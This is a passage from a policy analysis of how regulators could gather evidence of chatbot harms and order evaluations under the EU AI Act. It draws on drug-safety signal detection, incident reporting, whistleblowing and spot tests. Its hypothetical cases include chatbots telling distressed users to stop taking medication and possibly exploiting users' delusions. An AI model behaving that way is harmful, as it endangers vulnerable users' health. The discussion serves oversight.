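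A test of the rule on the UK's Yellow Card database covered the 15 newly marketed drugs with the most reports and produced 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Of these, 70% were side effects that doctors already knew about, which suggests that the method finds real problems. Another 13% probably came from the disease being treated. The remaining 17%, or about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also uses the PRR. Its *Draft guideline on the use of statistical signal detection methods* calls the results "signals of disproportionate reporting", a term that does not imply causation. The agency regularly screens reports from healthcare professionals. A study in an EMA catalogue used a different rule: at least three reports and a 95% confidence interval for the PRR entirely above 1. In the liver example, the interval runs from about 2.7 to 9.3.

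A signal does not prove that the drug caused the harm. Patients who take a drug for liver disease will have more liver failure than other patients whatever the drug does. A regulator that screens thousands of combinations of drugs and reactions will also find some high ratios by chance. The ratio also depends on what else people report: if thousands of people complain about a drug's taste, the share of its reports that mention liver failure falls, and the regulator can miss a real danger.

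Publicity can inflate the ratio by changing who reports. Suppose a television programme about the new drug and liver failure prompts 20 more people to report cases they would not otherwise have reported. The regulator now has 32 cases among 4,020 reports, and the PRR jumps from 5 to about 13, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. Law firms' advertisements for injured clients can have the same effect.

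Something like this may have happened with varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking. Reports of suicidal thoughts and other psychiatric problems rose sharply from 2007, amid press coverage and official warnings, and in 2009 the FDA required the label to carry its most prominent kind of warning. In 2016 a trial of about 8,000 smokers found no significant increase in such problems compared with a nicotine patch or a placebo, and the FDA removed the warning.

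### Applying the method to chatbots

An AI regulator could calculate the same ratio for chatbots if it had a large enough database of consistently classified complaints about many products. The calculation doesn't require the number of users, which providers seldom publish in detail. But a few chatbots account for much of the market, so "all other products" may mean two or three competitors. The products may also have different kinds of users. A companion chatbot that attracts lonely people will probably draw more reports of emotional distress than a coding assistant, even if it handles distress better.

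The regulator can't turn complaints into a rate of harm without usage figures. Forty complaints about medication advice may be less worrying for a chatbot with 500 million users than ten for one with a million. Because few users ask about medication, the regulator needs the number of conversations on that subject rather than the total number of users. Only the provider can estimate that number.

The evidence is also harder to inspect than in medicine. A doctor who reports a side effect has usually examined the patient and knows the dose. A conversation with a chatbot is private, and the user may have deleted it or not want an official to read it. The provider may still have a copy, but the regulator has to ask for it and comply with privacy law.

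A chatbot can give different answers to the same question because it generates text by sampling partly at random from likely words. A provider therefore does not refute a complaint by trying the complainant's question once and getting a safe answer.

Causation is often disputed even when everyone agrees on what the chatbot said. If a man stops taking his medication after a chatbot encourages him to, he might have stopped anyway, or might have asked because he had already decided to stop. The authority doesn't have to resolve this before it orders an evaluation. It can establish that the chatbot gives dangerous advice without establishing that the advice injured a particular person, and an evaluation can measure only the advice.

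### A complaint that others can reproduce

Officials can check a complaint much faster if it explains how to repeat the failure. A useful complaint might state that on 3 November 2026, between 14:00 and 17:00, a tester used the free web version of a chatbot with its memory of earlier conversations turned off. The tester sent the same series of 14 messages, attached to the complaint, in each of 200 new conversations. In 14 of those conversations (7%), the chatbot advised the user to stop taking lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder. A competitor's chatbot gave that advice in one of 200 conversations.

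The complaint should give the exact version number if the product shows it. Consumer apps often don't, so the complaint should also give the date and time, which the provider can use to find the version in its records. It should include every message, because an earlier one may have changed the answer. Relevant settings include the language, the type of account, any custom instructions and, for software developers, the "temperature", which controls how random the answers are.

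Officials need to know the number of attempts to judge whether a failure is common or rare, because a screenshot of one dangerous answer looks the same whether it came from a single attempt or from 10,000. With 14 failures in 200 attempts, the true rate for that series of messages probably lies between 4% and 11%. The competitor's result makes it harder for the provider to argue that the failure is unavoidable with current technology.

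It makes more sense for an authority to accept incomplete complaints and have an official try to fill the gaps than to require complete ones. Few ordinary users will put together a complete complaint, so an authority that insisted on one would hear mainly from researchers and rival companies.

### Independent research

Researchers are better placed to produce such evidence because they can test several chatbots with the same questions, have doctors grade the answers and publish the failure rates. Their results can show that a failure is repeatable and that it affects one product more than others.

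Published results can still mislead. Researchers may write questions designed to provoke failures that few real users would ask. They often test a model through its developer interface, which may lack the consumer app's filters. Journals and newspapers prefer striking results, so tests that a chatbot passes may never be published. The provider may also have replaced the model by the time a paper comes out. A regulator would therefore want the original transcripts, the grading instructions and a repeat of at least part of the experiment on the current product.

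The general-purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets a comparable standard for companies' own evaluations. Its chapter on systemic risks, copied in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The chapter also calls for evidence that results reflect behaviour outside the test. An authority could reasonably apply the same standard to a critic's research.

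### Incident reports that providers must file

Providers can see information that complainants and researchers can't, including the full conversation and the software version. The AI Act therefore requires them to report serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes this duty for high-risk systems as an early warning system for harmful patterns.

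Article 3(49), in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. If a chatbot tells a user to stop taking a heart drug and a relative intervenes before serious harm occurs, the event is only a near miss.

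As amended, the European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident as soon as it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The final deadline for reporting runs from the day the provider or the organisation using the system learns of the incident. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authority has seven days after receiving the report to take appropriate measures.

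The requirement not to alter the system helps preserve evidence, because a provider's first response to an accident may be to fix the software. The provider can still make an urgent repair, but the authority learns beforehand that the evidence will change.

Providers probably won't file many of these incident reports for some time. Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the article's start date as 2 August 2026, but the reporting duty covers only high-risk systems. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 amendments postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to 2 August 2028. In describing the provisional deal, the law firm Pinsent Masons listed incident reporting among the delayed duties. Many general-purpose products may never count as high-risk. Gardhouse, Oueslati and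 Kolt (2026) note in *Regulating AI Agents* that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, are not necessarily high-risk under the Act.

A separate duty covers the most capable models, whatever products other companies build on them. Article 55(1)(c), quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires providers of models with systemic risk to report relevant information about serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act sets no deadline in days, but the Code does. The Commission published a reporting template in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* (2025).

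| Harm | Article 73: latest report after learning of the incident | Code: first report after learning of the model's involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, broadly a breach that harms people in several member states | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | No separate deadline | 5 days |
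| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines also apply when the provider suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model led to the harm. The first report must identify the model and describe the harm, the chain of events and the provider's response. The provider must then send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved. The final report, due within 60 days of the resolution, adds a root cause analysis, including the inputs and outputs involved, and describes any related pattern of near misses. The Code treats harm to mental health as harm to health, so it could cover a case in which a chatbot made a user's delusions seriously worse.

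An authority can learn from an incident report which version to test and which messages to start from. But the provider decides whether its product probably contributed to the incident, and has reasons to conclude that it didn't. To make providers less reluctant to report, the Code states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. The number of reports is also a poor guide to safety, since a provider that looks hard for incidents will report more of them than one that doesn't look. The authority should compare the reports with complaints and lawsuits, and ask about any serious case that the provider left out.

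### How many public incidents leave a trace of compliance

In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined how far real incidents trigger the duties in existing rules. They started with 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. They kept 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026, after removing deliberate misuse, misinformation, scams, copyright disputes and other less relevant cases.

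The researchers then used automated text analysis to look for signs that organisations had complied with nine provisions. Two, on monitoring and incident reporting, came from the AI Act. Five came from a voluntary risk-management framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and two from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. For each provision that applied, the researchers classed the incident as compliant, partially compliant, non-compliant or lacking sufficient evidence.

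In 77.1% of the incidents, no evidence was found of the monitoring that the AI Act requires after a product goes on sale. Among the incidents judged to fall under Article 73 of the Act, 82.9% showed no sign of a report to an authority. Organisations had recalled, suspended or removed the system in 57.5% of cases, mostly after the harm had occurred. The GDPR applied to 219 incidents, but for 92.2% of those the public record contained too little to judge compliance.

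These figures measure what became public, not whether a legal duty existed or whether anyone broke it. The AI Act's duties did not apply during most of the period, and they cover only high-risk systems. A company can also report to an authority in confidence, which press articles would not show.

Mumtaz and colleagues put most weight on who discovered the problem. Organisations found only 24 of the 480 incidents through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the other 456. Mumtaz and colleagues classed 87.5% of the internally detected incidents as at least partially compliant with the AI Act's monitoring duty, against 5.3% of the rest. But they had used the method of detection as one of their indicators of compliance, which explains some of the gap. They also acknowledge that the internally detected group is small and that companies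 often fix problems before the public hears of them.

The count of 456 is more useful to a regulator. It overstates the share of all failures that outsiders find, for the same reason, but it suggests that outsiders reveal most of the failures that become public. A regulator that waited for companies to report would probably miss many of the cases it most needs to investigate.

### Whistleblowers and company documents

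Employees can reveal failures that a company has found but not disclosed. An engineer may know that an internal test produced dangerous advice, or that managers released the product anyway. The AI Office opened a channel for such reports in November 2025. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the channel is open to people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can report anonymously. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* describes a secure inbox through which the AI Office can ask them further questions without learning who they are.

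Since 2 August 2026, EU law has also protected people from retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act. Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* quotes an earlier warning from the Commission that employees who broke a non-disclosure agreement to make a report had no such protection.

A whistleblower may have seen only one team's work, may not know that another team fixed the problem, or may have a grudge. Anonymity makes those possibilities harder to check. A general claim that "the company ignores safety" is therefore much less useful than the name and date of a particular test. With that detail, the AI Office can demand the test results through a request for information and then rely on the company's own document without exposing the employee.

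Such a document is strong evidence because a company has little reason to invent a failure in its own product. The document can also show when managers learned of the problem, which matters for a later fine. Providers that have signed the Code must keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, results and safety measures for at least ten years after a model's release.

The authority should be more cautious about favourable documents. A report that the chatbot answered 98% of medical questions correctly may be based on a version that the provider has since replaced, or on single questions when the complaints concern long conversations. The authority should ask for the questions and individual answers as well as the summary, and for any tests that the provider started and abandoned.

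### Business customers and other authorities

A company that builds its product on somebody else's model, which the Act calls a downstream provider, may have records of thousands of conversations and may notice that dangerous answers became more common on the day the model changed. Downstream providers can complain to the AI Office about breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) requires the complaint to be "duly reasoned" and to contain enough information for the Commission to assess the alleged breach. The Commission encourages supporting evidence but does not require it.

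The authority has to allow for commercial motives, since the complainant may be in a dispute over price or may want to blame the model for faults in its own instructions and filters. To check for such faults, the authority can ask for the same messages to be run on the model with and without those instructions and filters. Fear may be a bigger obstacle, because few small companies will want to accuse a supplier they can't easily replace. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026) notes that the complainant must give its name, that the accused company can get access to the file, and that the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the file.

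None of the three channels is open to an outside researcher who finds evidence that a model's provider has neglected a systemic risk. The researcher is neither a downstream provider nor professionally connected to the company, and the general complaint form excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. The researcher can still publish the results or write to the AI Office, though there is no dedicated form for such reports.

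National authorities face a higher standard than the public when they refer a case. Under Article 75, as published by the European Commission, a national authority may ask the AI Office to assess a system if it has "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach. The authority must name the company, describe the facts and identify the provisions concerned. The AI Office must take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will use its powers. The Act's scientific panel can also send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning that a model may pose a systemic risk.

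A finding by another authority is useful evidence because officials have usually examined the evidence and heard the company. But it may concern a different question. A privacy regulator's decision that a provider stored conversations unlawfully doesn't show whether the chatbot's medical advice is dangerous. A settlement may contain no finding of fact, and two authorities that agree may have relied on the same newspaper report. The AI Office would need the transcripts and test results behind the decision, and the date of the version that the other authority examined.

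### The authority's own spot tests

An authority can try to confirm the other evidence by opening an ordinary account and using the product as a customer would. It controls the questions, can record every answer and doesn't need the provider's cooperation. If officials send the product the messages from several complaints and get the same dangerous advice, the provider can no longer dismiss the complaints as misremembered or invented.

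Spot tests have limits too. An official who pretends to be delusional may not write as a delusional person would, and a new account lacks the months of earlier conversations that may have influenced the answers in a real case. Spot tests also don't show whether a failure comes from the model, the provider's instructions or a filter that didn't work.

A handful of attempts can miss a real problem. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2% of conversations of a certain kind, an official who tests 20 such conversations has about a 67% chance of seeing nothing wrong. It takes 149 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once. For a failure rate of 0.1%, it takes about 3,000. Even that rate would produce about 1,000 dangerous answers a month if users held a million such conversations each month.

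A small spot test can therefore support a complaint but can do little to refute one. An authority that gets five safe answers should consider how serious the alleged harm is and how strong the other evidence is before closing the case. Running 3,000 long conversations through a consumer account would probably exceed the provider's usage limits, so an authority that wants to measure a rare failure will usually need access from the provider.

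## The routes to an evaluation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate routes for evaluating models and systems, and complaints about a chatbot can lead to either. Articles 88 to 94 cover models, and only the Commission, acting through the AI Office, may use them. Articles 75 to 79 cover systems. The AI Office supervises a chatbot whose maker also made the underlying model, while national authorities supervise most others.

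The AI Office can evaluate a model only to fill a gap in its information or to investigate a systemic risk. A national authority needs grounds to think that a system is dangerous or breaks the Act before evaluating it.

### Models: when the information is insufficient

The AI Office can start monitoring a model without suspecting anything. Article 89, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, lets it check whether providers comply with the Act and keep to the codes of practice they have signed. The Commission can request documents under Article 91, and the only condition is that it needs the information to assess compliance.

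The AI Office may, but need not, hold a structured dialogue with the provider before that request, before requesting access to the model, and before requesting corrective measures. In the dialogue before an access request, it can ask how the provider tests the model and what safeguards it has. Good answers may make an evaluation unnecessary.

Under Article 92(1)(a), the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess compliance if the information gathered under Article 91 is "insufficient". This condition does not require the AI Office to find that the model is dangerous. Under the US Toxic Substances Control Act, by contrast, the EPA usually has to find both that information about a chemical is lacking and that the chemical may present an unreasonable risk.

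The AI Office therefore doesn't need complaints to order this kind of evaluation, but complaints would help it decide which provider to question and defend that choice afterwards. When it requests access, it must tell the provider the purpose and reasons, and EU law requires its measures to be proportionate. If the only problem were an incomplete form, a court might well find that another letter would have been enough.

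The Act does not define "insufficient". Information is clearly insufficient if the provider refuses to answer or has never run the relevant test. The case is harder when a provider submits a report that looks thorough but the AI Office doubts its results. Reasonable doubt should arguably be enough, because officials can't verify a test result just by reading it, but the courts have not settled this.

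A provider could also object to how the AI Office gathered the information. The article refers to information gathered "pursuant to Article 91", so the provider could argue that the AI Office must send a formal request and wait for the answer, even after months of informal talks. The AI Office can avoid this argument by sending a short formal request early.

An evaluation on this ground can establish only whether the provider has met its duties. For an ordinary model, the main duties are to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Testing could show, for example, that the documentation misdescribes what the model can do. Providers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. None of these duties expressly requires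 a model to give safe medical advice.

The AI Office must consult the Board before the evaluation but does not need its agreement. Under Article 94, model providers have the same procedural rights that manufacturers have under the general market surveillance rules.

### Models: when the AI Office is investigating a systemic risk

Article 92(1)(b) lets the AI Office evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel. "In particular" implies that an alert is typical but not required, so the AI Office could also act on an incident report, published research or its own tests. It does not have to request information first, and the Act does not specify how strongly it must suspect the risk.

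This power covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold.

The risk must also be systemic. Under the Act, a systemic risk is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must come from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to, for example, public health. The Commission's examples, as quoted by Fortune (2026), include chemical and biological incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks and "harmful manipulation".

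It is doubtful that bad advice about medication counts as a systemic risk. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could harm public health through small errors repeated many times. But much weaker models also give bad medical advice, so the provider could argue that the danger isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. Bad advice also doesn't clearly fit the category of harmful manipulation, which the Code of Practice describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. The AI Office would have a better case if the model had learned to keep vulnerable users talking by agreeing with their delusions, and did so in many different products.

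### How a qualified alert works

Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the scientific panel may send an alert when it has "reason to suspect" that a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". It may also send one when it suspects that a model meets the conditions for having systemic risk but the Commission has not yet classified it that way.

"Reason to suspect" is a low standard of proof, but the risk itself must be specific. A warning that a named model helps users to culture a particular pathogen, with transcripts attached, would probably be enough, but a warning that advanced models might one day deceive people would not.

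An alert must identify the provider's point of contact, describe the relevant facts, give the panel's reasons and include any other information the panel considers relevant. The panel doesn't have to include test results. It can gather information on its own initiative, and it can hold a hearing if at least three members ask for one.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least a simple majority of the panel's members to vote for an alert. The Commission appointed 60 experts in June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), so an alert needs at least 31 votes. The regulation also requires the panel to adopt voting rules that cover a "silence procedure", in which a member who does not object normally counts as agreeing. If the panel used this procedure for alerts, an alert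 could pass without 31 experts replying.

During an investigation, before the panel votes, the expert leading one of its tasks can ask the AI Office to send a provider a formal information request. At least a third of the panel's members (20 of the 60) must agree, and the expert must show that the task cannot be done without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office can refuse.

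The AI Office must deal with an alert within two weeks of receiving a complete one. If it asks the panel for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the information arrives. The AI Office then decides whether to request information, evaluate the model or seek corrective measures, and it must inform the Board before it acts. It can also close the alert without acting, so even a unanimous panel can't force an evaluation.

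Under Article 90, the panel may send an alert about a concrete risk from any general-purpose model, but under Article 92, the AI Office can investigate systemic risks only in models with systemic risk. To evaluate any other model, the AI Office would have to rely on the ground that it has insufficient information to assess compliance, or the Commission would first have to designate the model as one with systemic risk.

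### What the Commission must show after an evaluation

Under Article 93, the Commission can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. "Substantiated" suggests that the concern must have evidence behind it, but the Commission doesn't have to prove that the harm will happen.

The other measures in the article need only be "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which set out the duties for ordinary models, without evaluating the model. That provision does not cover Article 55, which sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. If a provider has neglected its risk assessment, the Commission may therefore need an evaluation before it can order particular safeguards, although it can fine the provider for the breach without one.

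*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares the procedure for binding commitments to the one in EU competition law, which lets companies settle an investigation by changing their behaviour, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

The Commission can order urgent interim measures before it opens proceedings that could lead to a fine. But Article 5(3) of Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 requires a "prima facie finding of an infringement", so the Commission needs an apparent breach as well as a danger. If a model turned out to be dangerous even though its provider had met every duty, the Commission would have to use its ordinary power to restrict the model.

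The phrase "prima facie finding" also appears in EU competition law, where the Commission seldom orders interim measures. Its 2019 order against the chipmaker Broadcom was the first in 18 years. A model provider might also challenge the Commission's power to order interim measures under the AI Act, because the part of the Act on general-purpose models does not mention them. The Commission introduced them in a regulation based on its authority to set procedures for evaluations and fines.

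### Systems: when a product presents a risk

National authorities have less choice about whether to evaluate a system. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, an authority with "sufficient reason to consider" that an AI system presents a risk must evaluate whether it complies with the Act. The authority must pay particular attention to systems that endanger vulnerable groups, and the companies concerned must cooperate.

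The definition of risk comes from the general market surveillance rules. A product presents a risk if it could harm people's health or safety more than is reasonable and acceptable for its intended purpose, or under normal or reasonably foreseeable conditions of use. For AI systems, the relevant risks include those to fundamental rights. A provider therefore can't avoid an evaluation just by stating in its terms that its chatbot is not a doctor, because it is foreseeable that people will ask it about their medication.

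Such a duty is common in EU product law, including the rules on toys and radio equipment. As with the EPA's duty to require chemical tests, the authority decides for itself whether the threshold is met. Article 79 also does not prescribe testing, so an authority could conduct a nominal evaluation by reading the provider's documents.

If the authority finds a breach, it must require the company to correct it, or to withdraw or recall the system. It sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company doesn't do enough, the authority must provisionally restrict or ban the system in its own country and notify the Commission and the other member states. The measure counts as justified if none of them objects within three months, or within 30 days if the case concerns a prohibited practice.

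Article 75(2) covers general-purpose systems that organisations can use directly for at least one high-risk purpose, such as an office assistant that an employer could use to rank job applicants. If national authorities have "sufficient reason to consider" that such a system breaks the Act, they must cooperate with the AI Office to evaluate its compliance. Unlike Article 79, Article 75(2) requires a suspected breach, so evidence of danger alone is not enough.

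National authorities may also need to examine the model inside a system. If an authority can't finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help under Article 75(3). The AI Office then has 30 days to supply whatever information it considers relevant. For other systems, the authority can use Article 88(2) to ask the Commission to question a model's provider or evaluate the model, where this is necessary for the authority's own work and proportionate to it. The Act sets no deadline for the Commission to answer. The Future of Life Institute describes Article 88(2) as an important route to enforcement.

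### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Regulation 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. The AI Office already had powers over systems whose maker also made the model, but the Act did not exclude national authorities. The amended Article 75 makes the AI Office "exclusively competent" for these systems (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The article also covers systems whose model was made by another company in the same group.

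The AI Office now has the same exclusive role for AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines, regardless of who made the model. PPC Land lists Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and Google Search among these services.

Four kinds of system remain with national authorities even if one company made both the system and the model. They are:

- systems related to products that other EU safety laws cover, such as toys and medical devices
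- systems for critical infrastructure, such as electricity supply
- certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions
- systems for the administration of justice

If a model developer sold its own talking toy, a national authority would supervise the toy. If the developer marketed a version of its chatbot as a tool for diagnosing illness, that version could be a medical device, and its supervision would also move to a national authority.

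The new Article 75a sets out the AI Office's powers over the systems it supervises. The Office may open a formal investigation if it has "reasonable grounds to suspect non-compliance". Before that, it may use the ordinary powers of a market surveillance authority, on its own initiative or after a complaint. Officials can therefore demand documents, or buy a subscription under a cover identity and test the product, without meeting any threshold of suspicion.

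The text is less clear about orders for access to a system. It lists the powers that the AI Office may use before an investigation, then grants the power to order access "in addition" to those. A company could argue that the AI Office must first open an investigation, and so must have reasonable grounds for suspicion. The AI Office could reply that the paragraph on access does not mention suspicion. The AI Office could avoid the dispute by opening an investigation first, and a company can offer binding commitments only after an investigation has been opened.

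If the AI Office wants to search a company's premises and national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may ask why the AI Office suspects a breach and how serious the breach would be, but may not review whether the search is necessary. If a company refuses to submit to an investigation, the AI Office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of €36.5 billion, the maximum would be €5 million a day. The AI Office can also recover its costs if it finds a breach.

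The change may have weakened the duty to evaluate. Article 79 imposes that duty on the market surveillance authority "of a Member State", whereas Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of such an authority and repeatedly uses the word "may". On a plain reading, a national authority that has sufficient reason to think a small company's chatbot is dangerous must evaluate it, but the AI Office can choose whether to evaluate ChatGPT.

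The Omnibus also added Article 75(2a), which lets a national authority with "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach refer a system to the AI Office. The Office must decide within four months whether to use its powers, and an evaluation could take many more months after that.

Article 75a contains a looser version of the same right. It lets a national authority that has only "reason to suspect" a breach ask the AI Office to assess the matter, but it sets no deadline for a reply. An authority with weak evidence could use this provision to raise a concern early, then send a full request once it had stronger evidence.

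### How the wording compares

| Step | What the Act or its implementing rules require | Who decides | May or must |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Request for information | Information "necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance" | Commission | May |
| Evaluation of compliance | Information already gathered is "insufficient" | AI Office | May |
| Qualified alert | "Reason to suspect" a concrete risk | Scientific panel | May |
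| Evaluation of systemic risk | A systemic risk to investigate, "in particular" after an alert | AI Office | May |
| Order to reduce a systemic risk | "Serious and substantiated concern" arising from an evaluation | Commission | May |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall | "Necessary and appropriate" | Commission | May |
| Interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage and a "prima facie finding" of a breach | Commission | May |
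| **Systems** | | | |
| Document requests and spot tests | No suspicion | AI Office | May |
| Formal investigation | "Reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach | AI Office | May |
| Evaluation of a risky system | "Sufficient reason to consider" that it presents a risk | National authority | Must |
| Evaluation of a general-purpose system usable for a high-risk purpose | "Sufficient reason to consider" that it breaks the Act | National authorities, with the AI Office | Must |
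| Request with a four-month deadline for an answer | "Well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" a breach | National authority | May |
| Corrective action | Finding of a breach | National authority | Must |

A national authority appears to need stronger grounds to refer a case with a deadline than the AI Office needs to open an investigation. This may be deliberate, since 27 countries could otherwise send the AI Office more requests than it could handle. But the Act does not explain the difference between "reasonable grounds" and "well-founded and sufficient reasons", and the difference may be small in practice.

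EU competition law offers some guidance on "reasonable grounds". Before the Commission inspects a company's premises without warning, it must have sufficiently serious evidence to suspect an infringement. In 2020 the EU's General Court partly annulled an inspection decision against the French supermarket group Casino because the Commission lacked such evidence for one of the infringements it suspected. The Court of Justice later annulled the rest because the Commission had not properly recorded its interviews with suppliers. If the courts treat the AI Act the same way, the AI Office should keep a record of each conversation and test it relies on, including those from before it opened the case.

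### One complaint on both routes

Suppose the AI Office has 40 complaints that a chatbot tells distressed users to stop taking their medication. The chatbot's developer also made the model it runs on, which has systemic risk. Officials open ordinary accounts, send the messages from the complaints and get dangerous advice in several conversations.

On the system route, the AI Office supervises the chatbot and can ask the provider how often such conversations happen. But it can open an investigation only if it suspects a breach of the Act, and so far it has evidence only of a danger. The most relevant rule is the ban on exploiting people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. To breach it, the system must exploit such a vulnerability, materially distort the person's behaviour, and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

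A careless error about lithium would probably not qualify, but a pattern in which the chatbot detected users' delusions and encouraged their distrust of doctors might. Officials could test for this by sending the chatbot the same questions while posing as a calm user and as a delusional one. If the delusional user got worse advice, the AI Office would have much better grounds to investigate and to order access for a larger test. If both got the same bad advice, the product would be dangerous but perhaps lawful under the AI Act.

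The model route starts with whether the provider has complied, so the 40 complaints matter only as clues to that. Users can't file them through the Commission's channel for complaints about models. The Future of Life Institute suggests that Article 85 might let people complain about models to a national authority, which could then ask the Commission to act, but it notes that this reading remains unconfirmed in practice. The AI Office can still use what it learned on the system route, because Article 75a lets it use that information for any purpose of the Act.

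The AI Office could send the provider a formal request for its risk assessment and ask whether it had tested long conversations with vulnerable users. If the answers did not show whether the provider had met its duties, the AI Office could evaluate the model after consulting the Board. It could also evaluate the model directly for systemic risk, but would then have to explain why bad medication advice is a systemic risk. An order to add safeguards would require an evaluation that raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk.

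For these complaints, the system route is the better place to start, because officials would be testing the chatbot the users complained about and can run their first tests without the provider's permission. The model route becomes more useful if the dangerous advice persists when testers remove the chatbot's instructions and filters, since other companies' products built on the same model would probably have the same fault.

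If a small company had instead built the chatbot on another developer's model, a national authority would supervise the chatbot and would have to evaluate it once the authority had sufficient reason to consider it a risk. The small company could also complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. If that complaint led to proceedings, the Commission would have to let the company comment before closing them.

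### Dangers without a matching duty

An evaluation under Article 79 checks whether a system complies with the Act, but many systems have few requirements to meet so far. Although authorities have had the power to evaluate since August 2026, the main safety requirements for high-risk systems don't start until December 2027 or, for those built into regulated products, August 2028. Until then, an authority evaluating a system that ranks job applicants can check whether it uses a prohibited practice, but can't enforce the Act's requirements on accuracy or human oversight.

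If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, those requirements apply only if the company significantly changes the design afterwards. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules for models, so an evaluation of an older model before then may find shortcomings that are not yet breaches.

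The gap is permanent for a general chatbot that never becomes high-risk. It must tell users that they are talking to an AI and must not use prohibited practices, but the Act doesn't require its answers to be safe. Article 82 lets national authorities act against a dangerous system that complies with the Act, but only if the system is high-risk. An authority could therefore be obliged to evaluate a chatbot but, after confirming that it gives harmful advice, have no power under the Act to order a correction.

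Regulators may also be able to use other laws. The Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act in January 2026 over sexually explicit images connected with its Grok chatbot, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). But a case under another law has its own conditions, and an authority can't simply apply an AI Act evaluation order in that case.

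Legislators can give an evaluation something definite to test, as a new ban in the Act shows. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited certain systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. The ban covers a system not intended for this purpose if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the system lacks adequate safeguards. Testers can try to reproduce the outcome and check the safeguards. The Act has no comparable rule for a chatbot that tells people to stop taking their medication.

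National authorities also face a practical problem. They must send an Article 75(2a) request through their country's single point of contact, which every member state should have designated by August 2025. Marcelin (2026), in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, found that the Commission's list included contact points for only eight of the 27 member states in March 2026.

### Dialogue first, with a small staff

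The AI Office prefers to talk to providers before using any of these powers. It has held technical compliance dialogues with them since August 2025, and the European Commission announced in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that these would continue after August 2026 and "if anything, intensify". According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026.

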